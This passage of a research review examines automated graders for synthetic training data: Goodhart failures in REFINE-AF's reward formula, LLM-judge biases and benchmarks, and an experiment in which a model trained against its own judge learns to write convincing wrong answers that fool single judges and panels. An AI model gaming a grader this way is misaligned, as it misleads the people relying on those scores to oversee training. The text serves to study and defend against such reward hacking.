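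Together, the understandability and naturalness scores may partly have measured output length. Understandability exceeds naturalness by 0.014 in a dataset whose outputs average 160 in length, and by 0.069 in the dataset with the longest outputs, which average 478. The datasets in between mostly follow the same trend. The first version's rule included length directly, and longer outputs predicted a higher loss.

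Another difficulty is that the regression compared datasets, while REFINE-AF rewards single examples. Suppose one source has clear prose but teaches a student little. Datasets with more of that source will be more understandable but less useful, even if the clearer examples within each source are more useful. Cao and colleagues had some success applying their rule to single examples, so it may still work at that level. But REFINE-AF also changed the text being scored. Its generator writes both the input and the output of an example, and the formula treats the two together as a reply in a conversation.

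Finally, the loss is an imperfect measure of quality. It is low when a student assigns high probability to GPT-4's wording, so a correct answer in a different style gets no credit. OpenOrca, a public dataset, contains answers from both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Students trained on 1,000 of its GPT-4 answers had a loss of 0.955, compared with 1.028 for GPT-3.5 answers. GPT-4's answers may have been better, but training on them would give a lower loss even if they were not.

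The three examples that Cao and colleagues print from their selection suggest a preference for conversational style. The rule gave its best score to a wordy reply that restated the task before classifying a product review as negative. It gave a lower score to the correct answer "Electromagnetic spectrum", which Cao and colleagues say completed the task "without suitable interaction with human", though the question needed only a two-word answer.

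### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and they fit the faults of REFINE-AF's formula fairly well.

In the **regressional** variant, a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error. If quality and error vary equally and independently, a text that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can shrink the estimate to allow for the error. A regression already does this for the datasets it was fitted on. But a reward for a single example contains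 UniEval's full error, which would partly cancel out in an average over 1,000 texts.

An **extremal** failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Lowering the understandability of the worked example by 0.10 would take it to 0.678, below the lowest average in the regression data, 0.707. The average output lengths of REFINE-AF's generators, 18 to 25, were already outside the range of averages in the regression data, 151 to 478. The two papers may count in different units, such as words and tokens, but that could not explain so large a gap.

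A **causal** failure can occur when two things are correlated only because they share a cause, so changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then produces long answers that are no better.

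In the *Instruction Mining* data, the shared cause is probably the mix of sources. The six datasets with an average input length above 100 have understandability scores between 0.846 and 0.876, while the six with an average below 25 have scores between 0.707 and 0.751. This suggests that the score partly reflected where the examples came from. A generator would not make an example like those from a better source just by making it less understandable.

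In an **adversarial** failure, another agent with its own goals causes the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant include the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A generator trained on a reward has a similar incentive to raise its score by any available means. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates its grader, and considers the models it tested too weak to do this. Nothing suggests that REFINE-AF's small generators did so either, but reinforcement learning can still find the formula's other weaknesses by trial and error.

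El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, raising the measure eventually works against the goal. Otherwise, it may merely stop helping. Nobody has measured that distribution for REFINE-AF's formula, so it is unknown how much harm optimising it does.

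### The case for the formula

The rule did work as a filter on data that Cao and colleagues had not used to fit it. They used it to rank examples from OpenOrca, then compared students trained on the best-scoring examples with students trained on random ones. The table gives the students' losses on two sets of prompts, where lower is better.

| Student | Self-Instruct prompts: selected | Random | MT-Bench prompts: selected | Random |
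|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.958 | 1.001 | 0.711 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.653 | 0.659 |
| LLaMA 1 7B | 1.013 | 1.056 | 0.798 | 0.844 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with LoRA | 1.0698 | 1.0700 | 0.8624 | 0.8631 |

The selected data gave lower loss in every comparison, including those on MT-Bench, whose prompts were not used in the fit. With LoRA the advantage almost vanished, and results on Dolly, another unseen dataset, were mixed. Lower loss also did not reliably lead to more correct answers. On an average of four question-answering benchmarks, students trained on 10,000 selected examples scored 58.65, compared with 58.74 for those trained on random examples. With 40,000 examples, students trained on selected data scored 0.3 points higher.

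These results support using the formula to choose among existing texts, where its scores are related in the usual ways. They are weaker evidence for using it as a reward, because a generator can write texts whose scores don't follow those relationships.

Blind human ratings favour REFINE-AF, and Roy and colleagues write that their method made the students' answers more understandable, although the formula's sign would encourage the opposite. However, they fitted the coefficients on 80 of the 252 prompts they used for the ratings. The prompts could influence the reward only through five fitted numbers, so the overlap probably matters little. Separate ratings for the other 172 prompts would show whether it does.

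Training may also have been too short, at only 200 steps, and too constrained by the KL penalty for the generator to exploit the formula. The penalty can easily outweigh the possible gains in reward. If β were 0.1, the penalty for making an example ten times more probable would be over five times the reward gained by lowering understandability by 0.10.

The arithmetic therefore shows that the exploit is possible, but nobody has observed it. Roy and colleagues show that the total reward rose during training, without reporting its four scores separately. Plotting understandability on its own would show whether the generators began to write less clearly.

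## Which qualities can an automated grader judge reliably?

Pipelines newer than REFINE-AF tend to use LLM judges or larger reward models. These are far more capable than UniEval, but they still judge some qualities much better than others. Researchers measure how well a grader judges a quality by comparing its choices with known answers or with people's choices. Even two people prefer the same answer only 81–82% of the time on the chat benchmark MT-Bench (quoted in Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*), so a judge that agrees with a person 80% of the time on that benchmark does about as well as another person would.

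### Format, constraints and instruction-following

A program can check some constraints exactly, such as a limit of 100 words, but others need a judge. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 graders on 842 instructions with about five constraints each. For each instruction, a single model wrote eight responses, which kept differences in style small. People then marked which constraints each response met. One response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more.

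The judges worked through a checklist of the constraints. The team compared the judges' rankings with the human labels using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609, while people who had not helped to label the data scored 0.755. If there were no ties, those scores would mean that Gemini put about 80% of pairs in the right order and the people about 88%. The open models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.6 scored about 0.4.

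The judges' main weakness was missing violations. F1, a score from 0 to 1, combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.68 on violated constraints and 0.91 on satisfied ones, compared with 0.74 and 0.92 for people. The 0.91 is not far above the roughly 0.85 a judge would score by approving everything, because the responses met about three-quarters of all constraints. Qwen 3 32B scored 0.85 on satisfied constraints but only 0.34 on violated ones.

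Judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. Most judges ranked responses less accurately without a checklist. Dedicated reward models, which give only an overall score, all scored below 0.14.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on several qualities. For most prompts, it gives them one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage correct for a small reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters), a model fine-tuned for grading (LMUnit, 72 billion) and a general model used as a judge.

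| Quality tested | Skywork-Reward-V2 | LMUnit | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |

One of the precise instructions was "Answer without the letter u", which a one-line program can check without error. Newer judges may do better, but there is little reason to use a language model for this. The Skywork model had the highest average in *RewardBench 2* but scored only 0.133 in *IF-RewardBench*, so a grader that often finds the one good response may still be poor at ranking similar ones.

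Automated judges and people sometimes disagree about what an instruction means. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found weaker agreement on instruction-following than on fluency, largely because of one recurring pattern. For example, a model given the prompt "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief". The judge rated this response as good, while the human raters thought it missed the point. When such cases were accounted for, agreement was close to that for the other criteria.

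### Fluency, relevance and factual accuracy

Fluency is among the easiest qualities to judge. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), an automated judge's fluency scores for 100 outputs correlated at 0.86 with human scores. But modern generators seldom write ungrammatical text, so a fluency score does little to separate their good examples from the bad ones.

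Relevance is also fairly easy to judge, at least if the irrelevant answer is clearly off topic. For the relevance test in *RewardBench 2*, a language model altered each prompt slightly, and other models answered the altered version to produce the bad answers. The best reward models almost always preferred the answer to the original prompt.

For factual accuracy, the correlation with human scores in the same 100-output comparison was 0.88. The accuracy labels in *RewardBench 2* come from two language models that had to agree, so that part of the benchmark partly measures agreement with other models. JudgeBench is a harder test, with 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on it in March and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 95.6% of the time and GPT-4o 66.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.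 Reliable grading of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, and developers who grade millions of examples have a financial reason to choose a small one. Training against a judge can also produce wrong answers that are more persuasive than those in any benchmark.

### Style, depth and originality

Automated graders agree least with people on subjective criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters in eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% as high as agreement between people. Most of that gap disappeared on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. Combining several judges didn't help, because the combined score moved towards the judges' shared preferences instead of people's. The gap could be smaller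 in English, but agreement among judges is not proof that they are right.

Depth is hard to judge because more detail isn't always better. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for two ocean animals, and one answer named two while the other named three. An untrained judge praised the longer list as "more comprehensive", while a judge trained on preference data chose the answer that named two, as the user had asked. Judges can probably identify the more detailed answer more reliably than they can tell how much detail the user wanted.

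Neither *RewardBench 2* nor *IF-RewardBench* has a category for originality. Originality is also hard to define for a single text, because a judge that reads one story about a lighthouse keeper cannot detect that the generator has written the same story hundreds of times.

### Length, position and confident style

Norman and colleagues tested for position bias by showing each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. The deviation from 50% ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated by 12.5 points, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

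Swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias, but repeating the same test does not. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1 because it favoured the same position each time. Accepting only verdicts that survive the swap removes most of the bias but requires twice as many judgments. Judges are more sensitive to order when the choice is hard. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

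Norman and colleagues measured length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, which suggests that the strong preference for long answers found in studies from around 2023 has faded. But with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, so 21 values this close to zero are surprising. If longer answers in the benchmark are better on average, even a fair judge should show some positive correlation. The measure may therefore understate the effect. The team also used only one grading prompt and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they caution against assuming that length bias is gone in other settings.

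The effect of confident style on a judge's score is harder to isolate. A clean experiment would show a judge the same answer with and without phrases such as "I think" or "probably", and measure the change in score. Comparing confident answers with hesitant ones is not enough, because a hesitant writer is also more likely to be wrong. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) reports informal evidence of a related preference, based on reading a small judge's verdicts. Asked to choose the more coherent of two continuations of a text, the judge tended to pick the one that felt more complete, although the prompt told it to ignore completeness. Training it on pairs in which another model had deliberately spoiled one continuation helped to correct this.

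### Self-preference

Judges may also favour their own writing. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so to test for bias, Yang and colleagues compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

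Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The team recorded how often the judge chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they used pairs of equally good answers by two other models, named one of them the target, and recorded how often the judge chose the target both times. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of general habits such as indecision.

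LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of comparisons against a baseline of 42.2%, so it was biased against its own answers by 22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three scored close to zero. One of these, Llama 3.2 3B, hardly ever chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, so its score reflects an inability to judge the answers rather than fairness.

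The weak point is that other language models, GPT-5 and Gemini, judged which answers were equal in quality. Human experts sorted a sample of difficult cases into groups of equal quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. Some of the apparent bias could still reflect differences in quality that the two models failed to detect.

Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming. Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. In one test, Qwen 2.5 72B compared its own solutions to mathematics problems with another model's. When only one solution was correct and Qwen preferred its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still preferred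 it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen rarely got a problem wrong when the other model got it right.

Even the 86% may not be self-preference, because a model that makes a mistake on a problem may overlook the same mistake in anyone's solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better than a correct one. The figure for other models' wrong answers was 7.6 percentage points higher, so Llama judged these questions poorly but did not favour itself. About half of the earlier findings the team re-examined lost statistical significance under this control.

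Some bias remained. On open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B scored its own inferior answers 22.9 points higher than comparable answers by other models. Some models therefore do favour their own answers, but this bias is smaller and less universal than it appears from simple win rates. A judge may also favour student models trained on data from a related model, but this bias needs a different test because the judge is not reading its own text.

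### Why an average agreement figure can mislead

A raw percentage includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which explains only part of this one. If the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be 33.3%, and kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie and kappa appears to include them. Gemini may be good at choosing between clearly different answers and much worse at recognising when two are equally good.

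How well a judge does also depends on the benchmark. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Easy comparisons also raise average agreement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between a judge's scores and reference scores for chatbot answers. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

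### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In a March 2026 study, Landesberg tested whether a judge with a reasonable correlation can pick the best of several answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Landesberg compared its choices with the dataset's reference scores, which themselves only approximate quality.

Much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts, because both sets of scores tended to be high for all answers to some prompts and low for all answers to others. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have made.

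An extreme case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge scores three answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | True quality of answers 1, 2, 3 | Judge's scores | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 | Answer 3 (quality 7) |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | Answer 3 (quality 4) |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Answer 3 (quality 1) |

The correlation between quality and score across all nine answers is 0.80, because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy prompt higher than answers to the hard one. But it picks the worst answer to each prompt. Its choices have an average quality of 4, compared with 5 for random choices and 6 for the best ones.

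GPT-5 did better than this but still made poor choices, partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which of two answers was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of those pairs were very easy, and direct comparison did not do better in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

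Other judges varied widely. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement and Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19%. All five judges tested had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Most of the answers in the study came from different models or different system prompts. Judging may be harder when a developer samples several answers from one generator, because the answers are more alike. In a pilot that sampled answers this way, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so this estimate is very uncertain.

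Best-of-n sampling, DPO pairs and GRPO all depend on ranking answers to the same prompt, so a developer who uses them should test directly how well the grader does this. A filter with a fixed threshold also depends on how scores differ between prompts. If scores vary mostly with the prompt, the filter will mainly keep examples whose prompts are easy to answer well, whether or not the individual answer is good.

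### More accurate judgments do not always train better models

A judge can also be more useful for training without being more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, giving each criterion either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The team then compared the trained models and separately checked the judges' accuracy against the majority view of three stronger models.

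Ratings produced a better model than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. But with the stronger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings. With the weaker judge, Qwen 2.5 3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

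The likely explanation is that ratings give more varied rewards. If all eight answers to a prompt meet the same criteria, true/false verdicts give them equal rewards, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. A rating can still separate an answer that barely meets a criterion from one that meets it fully. Ratings reduced the share of tied rewards in all eight settings. Training can benefit even if some of the extra distinctions are wrong, as long as most are right.

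The gains were small. In one of the largest, a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is a language model from the same family as the stronger training judge, so part of the gain may reflect preferences the two models share. Accuracy and usefulness sometimes coincided, since asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the best overall judgment quality and usually produced the best models after training.

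Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best when it comes from the same family as the model being trained, so the top-ranked reward model can be the wrong choice for a given project.

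### When judges agree on the details but not on the winner

Judges could perceive two answers perfectly and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues separated what judges notice from how much weight they give it. They asked 21 judges to choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs, and also to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked about each attribute separately, with the answers shown in both orders.

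When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated A more insightful, but the judges split 11 to 8 on which answer was better overall. Seven human raters also agreed more on attributes (92.8%) than on the winner (57.6%) across 21 disputed cases.

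The team then estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's choices. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following the instruction than to correctness. These weights describe patterns in the choices, not the models' internal workings, but they were stable when the team estimated them from different halves of the data. In the preference dataset Nectar, the preferred answers tended to be more verbose, while in another dataset they tended to be less verbose. Whether a judge's preference for length counts as a bias therefore depends on the dataset used as the standard.

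Part of what developers call quality is therefore a choice of priorities, which they can make openly. The team kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights for the attributes from reference labels. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The new weights came from examples of the choices a developer wants, unlike the weights in REFINE-AF's formula.

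However, changing the weight given to each quality cannot help when a judge assesses the quality itself poorly, and judges often disagreed about factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. Two judges choosing at random would agree about half the time.

### What a score for one example leaves out

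All these graders receive an instruction and one or more answers to it, but not the rest of the dataset or the student model. However good the grader is, its score therefore can't reflect some properties, such as redundancy, which is why Self-Instruct needed a separate filter for overlapping instructions.

A grader that scores examples one at a time can't measure coverage. Suppose a pool has 90 algebra examples that score 5 and ten history examples that score 4. Keeping the best 90 raises the average score from 4.9 to 5 but leaves no history examples to train the student on, even though the grader scored every example correctly.

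A score also doesn't depend on which student model will train on the example. A short proof may deserve full marks but be too advanced for a model with one billion parameters, or teach nothing to a model that could already write it. To account for this, a grader would need information about the student, such as which problems it already solves.

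## Can a grader tell a correct answer from a convincing one?

Benchmarks such as JudgeBench test a judge on answers that weren't optimized for its approval. When a model is trained against a judge, a wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one if the judge accepts it. A model that can't find the correct answer may therefore learn to write wrong ones that look right.

### An experiment with a hidden answer key

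Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this using Qwen3 4B, a small open model. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The same model then acted as a reference-free judge and scored each answer from 0 to 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as acceptable. Zhou used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected. A program also checked the final answers against the dataset's solutions, but the judge had no access to the results and they were not used in training.

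Qwen3 4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason first, which would leave few errors to study. Zhou therefore switched off its reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a brief trace of the solution, which lowered its accuracy to about 21%.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge marked correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were actually correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

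When Zhou used the original, untrained judge throughout, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89% on a sample of 128 problems, so the answers themselves must have changed and the rise was not simply due to a more lenient judge. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, and they were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead of for passing the judge. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then barely moved, and accuracy rose by about three points.

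The effect doesn't appear every time. When Google's Gemma 3 12B was both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge accepts 1 − m of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones, so

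pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)f − a·m

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches 0.716 − 0.209.

Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. This bound follows from arithmetic alone, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment shows how close training can get to the bound. The average gap after training was 0.735, against a maximum of about 0.8.

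The formula also implies that projects are most at risk when the generator works near the limit of its ability, because it makes more errors that the judge could accept. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the gap can't exceed 0.05, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the generator's error rate before any training gives a rough warning score. In Zhou's experiments, higher scores were associated with larger gaps.

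### The same judge as a data filter

Zhou reports this judge's false-positive rate and the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Their sum is the true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. It was 0.651 + 0.313 = 0.964 before training and 0.906 + 0.059 = 0.965 after it. The table applies these rates to 1,000 synthetic answers that a developer might filter with this judge.

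| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 202 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Correct and accepted | 209 × 0.964 = 201 | 202 × 0.965 = 195 |
| Wrong and accepted | 791 × 0.651 = 515 | 798 × 0.906 = 723 |
| Total accepted | 716 | 918 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 201 / 716 = 28% | 195 / 918 = 21% |

Before training, the filter discards over a quarter of the data and raises the share of correct answers from 21% to 28%. After training, it raises the share only from 20% to 21%, so filtering has almost no benefit. Yet it accepts over a quarter more examples than before, which would look like progress to anyone without an answer key.

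The true-positive rate hardly changed, so testing the judge on correct answers alone would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to check a sample of accepted answers another way and repeat the check as the generator changes.

### Why a panel of judges fails too

An obvious response is to use a different judge, or several. Zhou had other models grade the same answers without retraining anything. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted it.

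| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Correct answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the training used only Qwen3 4B's verdicts. The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. Filtering this run's answers with the panel would give data that is about 23% correct. Training the model directly against the panel made things worse, raising the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which had no part in that reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

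Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. For example, if half of a model's wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, then each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were unrelated, three judges would all accept a wrong answer only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But convincing answers tend to fool all three at once, so the figure in this example is about 36% (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³). If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 73%, or to 97% if a majority vote is enough to accept an answer.

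Zhou proves a general version of this. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is, then so is any panel of those judges, provided that an extra yes vote never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Changing the voting rule therefore can't help with answers that every judge finds convincing. The proof assumes that a single shared signal drives all the verdicts, so it doesn't cover a judge that checks something else.

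Shared errors only partly explain the panel's failure here. If the three judges' errors had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after, based on multiplying the judges' separate acceptance rates. It actually accepted 44% and 55%. The calculated rate after training is still almost half because each judge was accepting so many wrong answers by then. None of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters, so a much stronger judge might have rejected more.

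Larger models also share errors, even when nobody has trained against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

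effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Adding more similar judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points, although a developer would need correct labels to identify that member. Some of these errors may reflect questions on which people also disagree, but the number of effective votes stayed near two on preference comparisons with fixed answers.

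Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs. Using more accurate judges may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors.

### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen3 4B judge that accepted these wrong answers could solve most of the problems itself. Zhou tried three ways of getting it to use that ability. The first was a prompt telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. With this prompt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers on the sample of 128 problems.

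In the second, the judge could still see the answer it was grading, but it had to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. An answer passed only if it matched that result. The judge's false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, meaning it passed about one wrong answer in the whole sample. Llama 3.1 8B's rate also fell, to 0.035.

The third method had the judge solve the problem before seeing the answer. On the full test set, this judge accepted 1.0% of the trained model's wrong answers and 97% of its correct ones. Of 1,000 answers, it would accept about 196 correct and 8 wrong, so 96% of the filtered data would be correct instead of 21%.

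A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. For a judge with an error rate of about 7%, the limit is about 7%, and the actual rate is lower because two solvers that are both wrong often get different numbers.

Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer anchors the judge's verdict to it, and that committing to an answer first removes the effect. But the experiments don't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the ordinary judge had too little room to reason. Its replies were limited to 256 tokens, in a format that put the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the proposed answer had reasoning switched on and a budget of 2,048 tokens. A fairer test would give both judges the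 same room to reason and vary only whether they must state an answer first. The advice for developers is the same under either explanation, but if the simpler one is right, an ordinary judge that reasons at length might do nearly as well as one that answers first.

Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model had not learned to fool it. The model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same in this short training, though the same judge would still remove nearly all the wrong examples if used as a filter.

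Having a judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each of a set of recent programming problems and compared their verdicts with hidden unit tests. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap between verdicts and test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge good enough for this method could often have written the example itself, so the method is most useful when the judge is stronger than the generator or has more time for each problem.

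### When the model is allowed to reason

The gap of 0.735 comes from a model that was deliberately kept from reasoning before it answered. When Zhou let the Qwen3 models reason first, their accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model's accuracy started at 0.893 and the gap was slightly negative (−0.041), meaning that the judge's scores understated its accuracy.

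A small gap doesn't mean that the judge could recognise errors, because most of the generator's answers were correct before filtering. In one run with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. But if the generator's accuracy stayed at its starting value of 0.836, wrong answers would make up only about a tenth of the accepted data (0.164 × 0.54 = 0.089, compared with at most 0.836 correct).

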